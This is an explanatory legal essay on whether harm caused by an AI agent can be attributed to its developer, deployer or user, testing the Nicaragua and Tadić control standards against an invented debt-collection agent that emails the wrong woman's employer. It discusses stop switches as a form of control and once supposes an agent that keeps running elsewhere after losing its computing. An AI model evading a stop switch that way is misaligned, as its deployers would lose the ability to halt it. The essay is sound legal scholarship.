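# Who answers for what an AI agent does: applying the tests of state responsibility to developers, deployers and users

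## What attribution means, and why AI agents raise the question

Attribution of conduct is the legal step of treating one actor's act as the act of another. International law has detailed rules for it because a state can act only through people, and because governments often work through people who hold no office, such as members of a militia they arm. AI agents give lawyers a reason to revisit those rules, because companies and individuals now hand tasks to software that carries them out with little supervision. When the software harms somebody, it can be hard to tell whose act that was.

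In an invented case, the owner of a building firm asks an AI agent to chase his overdue invoices, which is a lawful and ordinary task. The agent searches for each customer online, confuses one debtor with an unrelated woman of the same name, and emails her employer about the debt. She loses her job. Each of the following accounts may be true. The builder says he only wanted reminders sent to his own customers. Managers at the company that rents him the agent say that he chose the task and they never saw it. Lawyers for the laboratory that trained the underlying model say the laboratory has never heard of the builder or the woman.

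### The agent and the four roles around it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, with little human direction between them, by using tools such as an email account, a web browser or a means of running code. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Partnership on AI post published by Just Security, lists booking appointments, shopping online and writing software among the common uses. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) defines an agentic system as one that is able to take complex actions with little supervision and that somebody has permitted to do so. It contrasts such a system with a chatbot, which mostly supplies information that a person then uses to plan what to do. When an agent does that work instead, there is no longer a person in that role, who would have been the most obvious candidate for responsibility.

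An AI agent involves four roles. The developer trains the underlying model. The integrator turns the model into an agent by adding tools, permissions and standing instructions. The deployer puts the agent to work or offers it to others, and the user gives it a particular task. One company can fill several roles, as the rental company does if it also connected the model to an email account. Any of the four may be a principal, meaning a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent, human or artificial, acts.

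Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, observe that AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system. An AI system can therefore have tasks but no legal duties, and no court can hold it liable. Anyone who wants a remedy for the woman in the example has to find a person behind the agent, or a company, which is a legal person and can be sued.

An AI agent's action has too many causes for causation alone to settle who answers for it. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The trained model, the email connection, the rental and the builder's request all pass that test. Porter and colleagues also describe a "problem of many hands", in which so many people influence a complex system that it becomes very difficult to trace an outcome fairly to any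 one of them. Some further rule has to select among the causes, and a rule of attribution is one option.

### The two halves of a wrongful act

The law of state responsibility has an unusually full set of such rules. The International Law Commission (2007), the United Nations body that drafts statements of international law, set them out in its yearbook for 2001 as the Articles on State Responsibility, with a commentary on each. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) regards the attribution rules in Articles 4 to 11 as customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. It cites a 2025 United Nations compilation that found a further 88 decisions referring to the Articles.

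Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A soldier who drives an army lorry to the depot performs an act of the state but breaches no obligation. If a private citizen attacks a foreign embassy, the attack would be a breach had the state carried it out, but that does not make it attributable to the state.

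The International Law Commission deliberately kept the two conditions separate, so attributing an act to a state does not establish whether the act was lawful. The state's duties come from the rules of treaties and custom, which lawyers call primary rules, and the Articles take those duties as given. For this reason, neither fault, in the sense of an intention to harm, nor damage is a general requirement. Fault matters only where the particular duty has a mental element, as the prohibition of genocide does. As for damage, a state that has promised by treaty to enact a uniform law breaches that duty if it fails to enact the law, even if no other state can show a loss.

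The starting point is that private conduct does not belong to the state. In theory, the Commission noted, a state could answer for everyone who holds its nationality. International law avoids this so as to confine responsibility to what the state does as an organisation, and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The main routes by which conduct does become the state's are these:

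- Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function and however junior its officials.
- Under Article 5, the same holds for a body that is not an organ but that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private security firm whose staff guard prisoners.
- Under Article 8, the state answers for people who in fact act on its instructions or under its direction or control, though courts have disagreed about how much control that takes.
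- Under Article 11, conduct that was not the state's becomes so if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own.

Article 7 attributes the official conduct of organs and empowered bodies to the state even when they exceed their authority. A few other articles cover rarer situations, such as successful insurrections. Outside these cases, the state is not responsible for what other people do unless it has given a special undertaking.

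A state may be responsible for failing to prevent or respond to private acts, even when those acts are not attributable to it. When militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979, their act was not initially attributable to Iran. The International Court of Justice still held Iran responsible for its own lack of due diligence in that early period, because its authorities had taken no appropriate steps to protect the embassy. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue, and other Iranian authorities endorsed the policy. The court held that the occupation and the detention of the hostages were acts of the Iranian state from that point.

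### Tracing the act and paying for it

In computer security, "attribution" usually means what Chen and colleagues call technical attribution, which is the use of forensic tools to establish where an operation came from, what methods it used and what infrastructure carried it. Political attribution is a government's public accusation, which may rest on intelligence and need not meet any legal standard. Only legal attribution can establish responsibility under international law. It draws on the technical findings as evidence but does not follow from them automatically.

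The same distinction applies to an AI agent. Technical attribution would mean establishing which system sent the email, which model it ran on, whose account it used and what instruction preceded it. Even with complete and undisputed logs, the builder, the rental company and the laboratory could still disagree about whose act it was, because that depends on which relationship should count, and the logs only record what happened.

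Liability, in the sense of who pays, is a separate question. The International Law Commission pointed out that a state that lawfully takes private property for a public purpose may owe compensation even though it has done nothing wrong. An insurer pays for accidents it had no part in. National legal systems also have vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if it was not itself at fault; an employer's liability for an employee is the standard example. Attribution also has consequences beyond money, since a state responsible for a continuing wrongful act must stop it as well as repair the harm. In the invented case, a compensation fund could replace the woman's lost wages without settling who had to withdraw the accusation and keep the agent from sending another.

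### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that there is always a suitable person to hold responsible. The best-known argument is in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which considers machines that learn. Traditionally, he wrote, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is morally and legally responsible for the consequences of running it. But the manufacturer and operator of a learning machine are in principle unable to predict what it will do, and he argued that people cannot be responsible for behaviour they could not have predicted. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

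Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that no one could fairly be held responsible when such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. It seems unfair to blame the programmers for a choice they built the system to make for itself, or the commanding officer for an attack that the officer did not order and could not foresee. Nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon, since it cannot suffer.

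Both arguments are most persuasive about blame. They rest on the premise that a person must have been able to foresee or control an outcome to answer for it, but the law of state responsibility has no such general requirement. A state answers for what its police officers do in their official capacity whether or not a superior could have predicted it. If a legal system attributed an agent's acts to a principal in the same way, unpredictability alone would not create a gap in legal responsibility. Such a rule might still be unfair to the principal, and much of the disagreement about AI agents is really about whether it would be.

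Foresight still matters under particular duties. Just Security says international accountability for AI agents is uncertain partly because the agents are unpredictable, and state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms. That foreseeability requirement fairly describes duties to take reasonable care, which do not require anyone to guard against what nobody could expect, but it is too broad as a statement about attribution.

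The Articles' account of how a state acts raises another difficulty. The International Law Commission reasoned that a state cannot act by itself, so behind everything it does there must be people who did something or failed to do it. Chen and colleagues warn that AI systems operating with little or no human intervention obscure this human element. No human wrote the email to the woman's employer. People chose to train the model, connect it, rent it out and set it a task, and a lawyer could treat any of those choices as the relevant human conduct. But these choices are further from the harm than a soldier's decision to fire, and a different person made each one.

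### Companies as states, agents as militias

The proposed analogy compares a company or user to a state, and an AI agent to a militia. A government recruits, pays, arms and advises fighters, who then decide for themselves how to treat the next village. Similarly, a developer trains a model, an integrator gives it tools and permissions, and a user sets the goal, but the agent then takes steps that nobody specified. In both cases, the actor has some freedom to choose what it does, and those who equipped it hope to benefit from its work but disown a particular act. The tests for militias determine when a government is responsible for such an act anyway.

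Applying the tests of state responsibility to the developers, deployers and users of AI agents is only an analogy. The International Law Commission expressly left aside the responsibility of non-state entities, and Article 8 covers the conduct of "a person or group of persons", which an AI agent is not. The analogy has other weaknesses too.

If a court decides that the massacre was not the state's act, a prosecutor can still charge the militia fighters who carried it out. But no wrongdoer is left if a court decides that the email was not the act of the builder or of any company. A demanding test of attribution is therefore worse for the victim of an AI agent than for the victim of a militia, unless one of the companies has breached a duty of its own.

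International law also treats a state as a single principal. Its ministries may be separate legal persons in domestic law, but the state cannot escape international responsibility by dividing itself up. An AI agent may have four principals that really are separate, and the law generally respects the separateness of companies. Attribution may still be possible, since the Commission accepted that the same conduct may be attributable to several states at once, but having separate principals makes it harder to tell whom the agent was acting for. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways of designing an agent's attitude to risk. A "proxy" copies its user's attitude, while an "off-the-shelf tool" has an attitude that the developer sets or tightly limits. A reckless act therefore looks like the user's recklessness if the agent is a proxy, and much more like the developer's if it is an off-the-shelf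 tool.

The most serious difficulty is finding a duty that was breached. According to Just Security, international law does not bind companies directly; the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights offer them guidance, and their human rights commitments remain voluntary. A wrongful act requires a breach as well as attribution, so the Articles' rules on attribution alone would not give the woman a claim. The duty would have to come from national or European law, such as defamation or data protection law. Because attribution and breach are separate, a court could in principle take the rule about whose act it was from one body of law and the duty from another. It is uncertain how well the two would fit together, since the International Law Commission itself conceded that the basis of attribution is often closely linked to the particular obligation at stake.

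Legal writing on AI follows the same division. Work that applies the tests of state responsibility mostly concerns systems that states deploy, such as autonomous weapons, and the cyber operations that Chen and colleagues examine. Work on private supply chains mostly relies on agency law, which governs people who act for others, and tort law, which governs civil wrongs such as negligence. Applying a test from the militia cases to a software company therefore usually extends the law, and the strength of the argument depends on how well the analogy fits.

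There are five competing positions on who should answer for harm caused by an AI agent. Under effective control, a principal should answer only when it directed or controlled the particular operation in which the harm occurred. Under overall control, it is enough that the principal equipped or financed the agent and helped to plan its activity in general. A third position treats the agent as entirely the principal's instrument, so that everything it does in that role is the principal's own act, even when it goes beyond its instructions. A due diligence approach attributes the agent's act to no one and holds each company responsible for its own failure to take reasonable steps against the harm. The last position is that contract, agency and tort law are already sufficient, and that lawyers have nothing to gain by borrowing from the law of state responsibility.

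## The case for effective control

Of the five positions, effective control makes it hardest to hold a principal responsible, because only control over the particular operation in which the harm occurred counts. A principal may have paid and armed the people involved and hoped they would succeed, yet not be responsible for what they did. The test comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, which lawyers usually call *Nicaragua*.

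### What the United States did for the Contras

The Contras were armed groups that fought Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government in the 1980s. Small bands were active before the United States became involved, and a Nicaraguan commander testified that they mainly rustled cattle and killed some civilians near the northern border. American money began to reach them in 1981. According to press reports, the force grew from about 500 men that December to 12,000 by November 1983.

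The Court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, one of the two main Contra groups. American agencies also supplied aircraft and intelligence on Sandinista troop movements, and their advisers worked closely with the Contras to plan some operations. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, described something close to command. He swore that the CIA had chosen or approved the group's political leaders. He also swore that it told the fighters to spare farms and crops in 1983 and gave the opposite order in 1984.

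Nicaragua wanted the Court to hold the United States responsible for murders, kidnappings and torture by Contra fighters. Its lawyers argued that the Contras were mercenaries with no real autonomy, so the United States was responsible for their offences as it would be for those of any force under its command. They also pointed out that every Contra offensive had followed new American funding. The Court accepted that an offensive might have to wait for the money, but not that the United States had provided each sum in order to launch a particular offensive, or had planned the offensive itself.

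The Court declined to treat the Contras as equivalent to an American organ, then considered whether their violations were American acts on some narrower basis. It held that American participation, "even if preponderant or decisive", in financing, training and equipping the force, selecting its targets and planning the whole of its operation was still insufficient. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred, because Contra fighters could well have committed such acts without American control.

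The state must control the operation, but it need not control every wrong committed in it. Mačák points this out in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission’s Articles on State Responsibility* (2016), and it makes the test somewhat less strict than it first appears. If American officers had run a raid on a village from start to finish, Nicaragua would not have needed to prove that they ordered each killing.

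The Court did attribute another set of attacks to the United States, in which Latin American operatives working for the CIA raided Nicaraguan ports and oil installations by speedboat. The American government supplied the boats, guns and ammunition, and the CIA supplied a "mother ship". Nobody proved that American military personnel took a direct part, but the Court attributed the raids to the United States because American agents had helped to plan, direct and support them. It did not use the words "effective control" there, though Mačák mentions two scholars, Cameron and Chetail, who read the finding as a case in which the test was met. On that reading, a state can control an operation even if none of its own soldiers takes a direct part.

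The United States still had to answer for its own conduct towards Nicaragua, and the Court held that arming and training the Contras was itself unlawful. The Court also considered a 1983 CIA manual on psychological operations, which discussed shooting a citizen who tried to leave an occupied town and explained how to "neutralize" judges and police officers. It found that the United States had encouraged breaches of humanitarian law by issuing the manual, but it did not treat any resulting killings as acts of the United States.

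### Article 8 and Srebrenica

Effective control entered the Articles on State Responsibility as a way of loosening their rule on private conduct, despite its reputation for strictness. Mačák traces the drafting from 1974, when Roberto Ago, who was leading the International Law Commission's work on the subject, proposed to attribute private conduct to a state only where a person was "acting on behalf of" it. He meant people whom state organs had actually appointed to carry out a task. James Crawford, who later took over the work, thought this too narrow, because an express instruction is very hard to prove in the very operations that a state would want to deny. In 1998 he drew on *Nicaragua* to propose wording that covered people acting on a state's instructions or under its "direction and control". The Commission's drafting committee then changed "and" to "or", which gave Article 8 its present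 form.

Chen and colleagues describe the *Nicaragua* standard as consistent with the text that became Article 8. Under the Commission's commentary, the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and the conduct complained of must have been an integral part of it.

The Court confirmed the test in 2007 in the *Bosnian Genocide* case. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. Bosnia and Herzegovina argued that Serbia was responsible because its government had given the Bosnian Serb army considerable military and financial support. The Court held that the killings were genocide, and then had to decide whether they were attributable to Serbia.

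Bosnia's lawyers argued that because genocide can consist of many separate acts, spread over time and territory, the Court should assess Belgrade's control over the whole body of operations. The Court instead required instructions or effective control for each operation in which violations occurred. It held that the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrong unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. The evidence indicated that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade or its effective control. The genocide was therefore not Serbia's act, although Serbia had breached its own duty to try to prevent it.

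The gravity of the harm therefore did not relax the test. If a court applied the same rule to AI agents, a victim could not establish attribution by showing that the damage was catastrophic or that the agent caused it in many small steps.

### Instructions, direction and control

Lawyers often conflate the three terms in Article 8 (instructions, direction and control). The Commission's commentary treats any one of the three as sufficient, but then discusses direction and control as if they were the same, as Crawford did in his later book. Antonio Cassese, a judge at the Yugoslavia tribunal, instead grouped direction with instructions. Mačák argues that all three are separate grounds, relying mainly on the drafting committee's decision to replace "and" with "or". That decision is good evidence of what the drafters intended but weaker evidence of settled law, since Mačák concedes that neither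 courts nor scholars have established exactly what direction means.

On his reading, a state gives instructions when it decides on an act and tells a subordinate to carry it out. If a government tells a university's IT department to overload a chosen website with traffic, the government is responsible for the attack. A general appeal to patriotic hackers is not an instruction, and neither is a goal they share with the government.

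Direction requires a continuing relationship in which the state guides people subordinate to it. The state may then answer for an act it never expressly ordered. Mačák's example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly destroyed about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Separate teams are said to have programmed parts of it, probably without knowing about the larger project, and some may have been criminal groups working under contract. Mačák thinks whoever managed those teams guided them too continuously for the guidance to count as "instructions", but too distantly for it to count as "control". Threats or inducements, such as payment, can be evidence of such a relationship.

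Mačák adopts the scholar Stefan Talmon's definition of control, which requires that the state be able to control the beginning of an operation, the way it is carried out, and its end. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, uses the same definition in its online guide to cyber law and reports that some states have expressly adopted effective control for cyber operations. Ordinary sponsorship does not come close to meeting this test. China has reportedly funded and trained universities that allegedly took part in cyber attacks, but Mačák says this support would not satisfy the test even if the reports are accurate.

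If the grounds are separate, a deployer that gives a precise order and then pays no attention could be responsible for an AI agent's act, and so could one that supervises every step but never orders the harmful one.

### Why a strict test might be fair

The main argument for effective control is that people should answer for the acts they controlled. Mačák connects the test to an assumption behind the law of international responsibility, that only acts willed by an autonomous person may be attributed to that person. A government that has armed 12,000 fighters has not willed everything they do. If arming them were enough for attribution, the government would have to answer even for acts that it had forbidden or could not have known about. A strict test also lets a principal work out in advance what it will answer for, because the principal knows which operations it is running.

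This argument applies reasonably well to companies. A cloud provider rents computers to thousands of customers, and an AI agent on one of those computers may defraud a pensioner. The agent could not have run without the provider's equipment, but the provider did not choose the target or the method and may not have known the agent existed. Most people would want to know what else the provider had done before treating the fraud as the provider's own act.

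Mačák also argues that a looser test would make it easier for governments to bring unfounded accusations against their rivals. Such accusations can be dangerous because, as Chen and colleagues explain, attribution helps determine whether a state may lawfully respond with countermeasures or even in self-defence. But that danger is a poor reason to protect a software company, whose accuser will normally go to court and cannot lawfully attack its servers.

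Critics reply that the test makes it far too easy for governments to hide their part in cyber operations. Mačák accepts that the bar is very high, and notes that the Court found the test unmet in both of its prominent applications. He is not persuaded by reported proposals for a looser test in cyberspace, because he finds little evidence that states have accepted one in practice. His objection concerns what international law currently is. A legislature writing a rule for AI agents could choose a different test, and would have to consider whether the strict one is fair to the person harmed.

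Part of the justification for effective control also does not apply when the subordinate is a machine. The Court held that the Contras remained responsible for their own acts, whereas an AI agent cannot be responsible for what it does. A strict test can still be fair to the deployer, but it no longer puts responsibility on the one who chose to do wrong.

### One deployer and one agent

The test is easier to apply to a simpler version of the invoice case. Suppose the building firm installs its own AI agent and pays for the computing, so it is both deployer and user. The owner types a single goal, "Get the overdue invoices paid." The agent makes the same mistake as before and emails the woman's employer.

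*Treaty-Following AI*, an article about agents that states deploy, makes the most developed argument that a deployer has effective control of its agent. It proposes that states build agents that follow the state's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Such a treaty would work better if each state answered for its agents, so the article looks for a basis for that responsibility in the existing rules.

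Article 8 mentions only persons and groups, so the paper cites the legal scholar Haataja, who points out that the Commission's commentary also mentions "persons or entities". That phrase could be read to include software, though the drafters plainly had human beings in mind.

*Treaty-Following AI* bases its account of control on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. The article presents three indicators of effective control: the state determines the execution and course of the specific operation, it can cause the activities that make up the operation to occur, or it can order activities already under way to stop. The article argues that a state naturally meets these conditions for an agent it deploys, because the state prompts the agent, supplies the infrastructure that every step depends on, and will or should be able to halt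 the agent at a moment's notice.

The article deals only briefly with agents that private companies deploy and does not extend this argument to them. If the argument is applied by analogy to the building firm, though, the email was the firm's act, because the firm set the goal, paid for the computing and could have switched the agent off.

One objection is that an agent capable of ignoring the law hardly seems to be under effective control. *Treaty-Following AI* replies that states control people and AI systems differently. A militia obeys because its sponsor may later punish it or withdraw support, and states do not usually attach devices to their human agents to force immediate obedience. An AI agent can be technically restricted while it runs, and it depends completely and immediately on its deployer's computers. The article suggests that both relationships are valid forms of effective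 control, but leaves the full argument to later work.

### Is a stop switch enough?

*Nicaragua* gives reasons to doubt each part of this argument. A committee of the United States Congress had concluded that Washington could control the Contras only by stopping its aid. The Court called this a potential for control and considered how far the United States had actually used it. That passage concerned whether the Contras were equivalent to an American organ, but Mačák also relies on it for Article 8, arguing that the possibility of cutting off aid did not suffice for responsibility.

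A stop switch is admittedly more powerful than a threat to withhold money. When Congress ended military aid in October 1984, the Contras kept fighting. An AI agent that loses its computing stops at once, unless it has found somewhere else to run. *Treaty-Following AI* is therefore right that a deployer has far more power over its agent than a state has over an armed group it funds.

But it is a power only over whether the operation continues. Talmon's formula joins that with "and" to the beginning of the operation and the way it is carried out, so all three are required. *Treaty-Following AI* joins the indicators from the Tallinn Manual with "or", so the power to order a stop could be enough by itself. If it were, an internet provider able to disconnect the building firm's office would also have effective control over the agent.

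One could reply that Talmon's formula requires a state to be *able* to control the operation, and that a deployer with a stop switch and adjustable permissions has considerable ability, so choosing not to use it would be no escape from responsibility. But the Court wanted evidence that the United States had exercised control. If ability alone had been enough, the result would have been different for at least some of the Contras' operations.

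Timing also matters, because an agent can send an email in a second. An owner who watches it write to the woman's employer and lets the message go has a real choice, because he could stop it, but if he is asleep, the switch gives him no influence over the message. A stop switch is therefore good evidence of control only when somebody is using it to supervise the agent.

The argument from computing is weaker still. The Court found that, for at least one period, the Contras could not have conducted their most significant operations without American support. It called this finding fundamental but still refused to attribute the Contras' violations to the United States. Indispensable support makes an operation possible but does not determine what happens in it, and the same is true of the computing and electricity that an AI agent needs.

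Restrictions that the firm sets in advance are more promising. If the owner allows the agent to write only to addresses on his customer list, he has shaped how it will carry out the task, even if he never looks at it again. An email to one of those addresses, in a form he has approved, is much closer to an operation under his control. In the example, however, he set no such limit. He may well have been careless, but he left the choice to the agent and did not make it himself.

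### Is a goal an instruction?

The rest of the argument in *Treaty-Following AI* is that deployers prompt their agents, so the agents act on instructions. Prompting is undoubtedly a form of instruction, and the building firm did instruct its agent to get the invoices paid, but it did not mention writing to anybody's employer.

Mačák's account of vague instructions partly supports both sides. A state need not specify every detail, and if it is intentionally vague, it risks its subordinates interpreting its words in a way that makes it responsible. But however broad the wording, the instructions must show a will to authorise the unlawful conduct. He illustrates this with the embassy seizure in Tehran. Ayatollah Khomeini had earlier called on young Iranians to expand their attacks against the United States and Israel "with all their might", but the Court held that this did not authorise them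 to invade and seize the embassy.

By that standard, a one-line goal does not usually authorise harmful means. "Get the overdue invoices paid" is less inflammatory than Khomeini's appeal and has an entirely lawful purpose. The agent had ordinary ways of achieving it, such as sending reminders to customers. Looking up a customer's address would be incidental to the task. It is much harder to describe an accusation sent to a stranger's employer in that way, and Mačák would not attribute conduct that goes beyond what is incidental to the authorised action. (Disobedience of an express prohibition is a further problem, on which the rules for state organs are different.)

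Small changes in the owner's wording could alter the result. If he had typed "Do whatever it takes, I don't care how", a court could reasonably find that he had accepted harsh methods and their risks. If he had told the agent to write to the employer of everyone on the overdue list, the email would be part of an operation he had ordered, and misidentifying the woman would be a mistake in carrying it out. That mistake should not relieve him of responsibility, because control or instruction needs to cover only the operation, not each wrong within it.

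Here the strict test is harder to defend for agents than for militias. A sponsor can expect human fighters to ask what an unclear order means, or to know from experience what it leaves out. The owner of the building firm bought an agent precisely so that he would not have to specify the steps. Arguably, someone who delegates the choice of means has authorised whatever means the agent selects. Mačák's reading does not go that far, however, and a court that did would hold the deployer responsible for delegating, whether or not the deployer had controlled anything.

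### From constant supervision to days alone

Suppose a clerk at the building firm reads every email the agent drafts, and none is sent until she approves it. She starts the operation, decides how it proceeds and can end it. When she approves the message to the woman's employer, it is the firm's act even under a strict reading of effective control. This is true although the agent found the wrong woman and wrote the text, just as the speedboat attacks were acts of the United States although the operatives carried them out.

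The answer is less certain if the clerk approves fifty messages at a time without reading them. She formally decides each one, but the Court emphasised control that a state actually exercised, which suggests that approval without reading should count for little. A court might look instead at how the firm has dealt with the agent over time. If the clerk has spent weeks correcting the agent's drafts and telling it to be firmer with late payers, the firm may have directed it in Mačák's sense, even though nobody ordered this particular email.

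Suppose the owner types his goal on Monday and does not look at the agent again. On Thursday night it finds the woman's workplace and writes to her employer. Whether the firm had effective control depends partly on what counts as the operation, which is clearer for a militia's raid than for software that works continuously. If the operation is the whole week's debt collection, the firm began it, chose its purpose and could have ended it. If it is only the approach to this employer, the firm did not know about it. *Bosnian Genocide* supports the narrower reading, since the Court would not assess control over a whole campaign. Even on the broader reading, the agent, not the firm, chose how to do the work.

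On a strict reading, then, Thursday's email is not the firm's act. The woman would have to show that the firm broke a duty of its own, perhaps by letting the agent write to strangers with nobody checking. On the reading in *Treaty-Following AI*, the email is the firm's act, just as if the clerk had approved it, because the firm gave the prompt, paid for the computing and could turn the agent off. That result is better for the woman, and many people will find it fairer. But it would hold the firm responsible because it started the agent and could have stopped it, even if nobody at the firm had steered the agent since Monday.

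## The case for overall control

On a strict reading, the effective control test covers neither the building firm that left its agent alone for days nor the laboratory that trained the model. The looser test of overall control could cover both, because it depends on the general relationship between a principal and those who act for it. A principal can meet this test without knowing about the operation in which the harm occurred.

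### The question in *Tadić*

The test comes from the appeal in the criminal case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb tried for crimes against Muslims in the Prijedor district of Bosnia in 1992. Some of the charges were for "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, war crimes that exist only in an international conflict. The trial judges acquitted him on those charges. They treated the war as international until 19 May 1992, when the Yugoslav army formally withdrew from Bosnia. After that, the fighting appeared to be between Bosnia's government and Bosnian Serbs. It was international only if the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro.

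The appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal, the ICTY (1999), found nothing in humanitarian law that settled when fighters act for a foreign state, so they turned to the law of state responsibility. The prosecution had urged them not to, arguing that rules about the responsibility of states would give absurd results in a trial about one man's guilt. The judges replied that both settings raise the same preliminary question of when a private person counts as acting for a state, and on that basis they could assess *Nicaragua* in a criminal case.

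The judges' first criticism of effective control concerned the purpose of attribution, which is to stop a government from escaping responsibility by having private people do what its officials could not or should not do. They saw no reason why that purpose should require the same high degree of control in every case.

They also argued that courts and states had not followed *Nicaragua* on military groups, and they treated this as decisive. In *Yeager*, Iranian revolutionary guards forced Americans out of their house in February 1979, kept them in a Hilton hotel for three days and took their money at the airport. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal attributed these acts to Iran without asking whether anyone had ordered them. In *Loizidou*, the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for the policies of the authorities in northern Cyprus, where it had large numbers of troops,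 and thought it unnecessary to decide whether Turkey controlled those policies in detail.

Neither precedent is an exact match. The claims tribunal relied partly on the fact that the guards were doing the work of police and customs officers, and the ICTY judges conceded that *Loizidou* did not concern an armed group. The cases are good evidence that courts did not always require proof of specific orders, but weaker evidence that they had agreed on what to require instead.

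Under the test the judges adopted, a state must equip and finance the group and also coordinate its military activity or help with the general planning. It need not choose targets, plan each operation or order the wrongful act. Money, weapons and training alone are not enough. The judges mentioned liberation movements such as the PLO and the ANC, to which some states gave bases and military aid. Even the governments fighting those movements did not attribute the movements' acts to the states that helped them.

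The Bosnian Serb army had mostly the same commanders, weapons and suppliers as the Yugoslav units it replaced, and Belgrade still paid its officers. Besides giving this support, Belgrade took part in directing and supervising the army's operations. The trial judges had looked for orders from Belgrade that overrode the local commanders. The appeal judges thought such orders would hardly ever have been necessary, because the two armies had the same goals. The International Crimes Database entry *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* records that the appeal judges classified the later conflict as international, reversed the acquittal and found Tadić guilty of grave breaches.

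### Organised groups and everyone else

Overall control applies only to organised, hierarchical groups. For an individual or a loose group, the *Tadić* judges kept a standard close to that of *Nicaragua*. The state must have given specific instructions to commit the act or publicly approved it afterwards. The judges explained the embassy seizure in Tehran this way, since the students were not an organised armed group.

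The judges drew the line there because an armed unit has a chain of command and a set of rules, and its members normally conform to its standards instead of acting on their own. A state that controls the unit from the top can therefore influence fighters it never deals with. A lone recruit has no such structure, so only an instruction can connect the state to what he does. An organised group also carries out a series of activities, and in the judges' view a state with overall control must answer for all of them, whether or not it asked for each one.

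One of the judges' examples relaxes the rule for individuals. A state asks a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, and he seriously mistreats the diplomat instead. The judges thought the state would be responsible because it had entrusted him with a specific task on its behalf, even though it had asked only for something lawful. They reasoned by analogy with officials who exceed their authority. The example is hard to reconcile with their later summary of the law, which requires the state to have given an individual specific instructions for the particular act.

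### Sponsors at arm's length

The best argument for overall control is that a strict test makes it easy for sponsors to avoid responsibility. A government can pay and arm a militia and agree on the aims of its campaign, then keep its own officers away when the commanders decide what to do with a captured village. According to the ICTY, Belgrade deliberately masked its commanding role so that the Bosnian Serbs would look like partners. The judges warned that accepting such appearances would invite others to escape responsibility by superficially reorganising their forces or simply declaring them independent.

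Rowe, in *In Search of Lost Crime*, applies this argument to present-day wars. He points out that state forces once committed most atrocities but armed groups have committed many of those in recent decades, and that the effective control test lets the states behind these groups avoid accountability. He wants the International Court of Justice to adopt overall control, but only for armed conflict, so applying the test to AI agents goes beyond his proposal.

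### The Court's answer and Cassese's reply

The International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in *Bosnian Genocide*. It pointed out that the ICTY's task was to try individuals, so the tribunal's views on state responsibility carried less weight than its findings on criminal guilt. The Court accepted that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international. But a state can be involved deeply enough to make a conflict international without being responsible for every act its allies commit in it, so the same test need not decide both questions.

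It objected mainly that overall control stretched the necessary connection between a state's organs and the wrongful act almost to breaking point. Maddocks (2025) adds in *Iran and Its Proxies* that a test based on the state's general relationship with a group confuses control under Article 8 with the separate question of whether the group is in effect an organ of the state.

Antonio Cassese, an appeal judge in *Tadić*, replied within the year. In *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, Cassese (2007) accepted that the tribunal had needed to classify a conflict. But he argued that it had deliberately used the rules of state responsibility, because humanitarian law offered no help, and had proposed overall control as a general test for attributing the acts of organised groups. He also criticised the Court for relying on *Nicaragua* without showing that effective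 control had a basis in custom or practice, whereas the tribunal had cited both cases and state practice.

Cassese was plainly right about what the tribunal meant to do, since it wrote in its judgment that the conditions for attribution must be the same in both settings. His complaint about practice is also fair, although the tribunal's own precedents were mixed. Neither point resolves the Court's main objection, which is about how much a state ought to answer for. The choice of test mattered a great deal for the Bosnian Serb army. The ICTY found that Belgrade had general control over the Bosnian Serbs from 1992 to 1995, yet the Court did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia.

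### Militias in Syria and hackers in Russia

Maddocks, who teaches law at West Point, applies both tests to armed groups that Iran supports. During the Syrian civil war, Iran trained and equipped Shi'a militias and sent Revolutionary Guard officers to guide the fighting on the government's side. She concludes that the militias' indiscriminate attacks during the assault on Aleppo are attributable to Iran if overall control is the right standard. Attribution is doubtful under effective control, because Hezbollah fighters often commanded the militias in the field. She thinks even an Iranian officer's command of an operation might not be enough if he had no tactical control over the violations themselves, which is a stricter reading than Mačák's.

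Maddocks argues that effective control, usually the harder test to meet, might be the easier one in her other example, Iran's support for Hamas. Iran gave Hamas weapons, money and training, but Hamas guarded its independence, and Iran did not take part in planning its military operations in general. Overall control would therefore be hard to establish. But some reports described close Iranian involvement in the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, and effective control might be easier to show if Iran had helped to plan and carry out that one operation. She doubts that the test was met, since American and Israeli officials said they had no evidence that Iran planned the attack, and Hamas said it carried out the attack entirely on its own.

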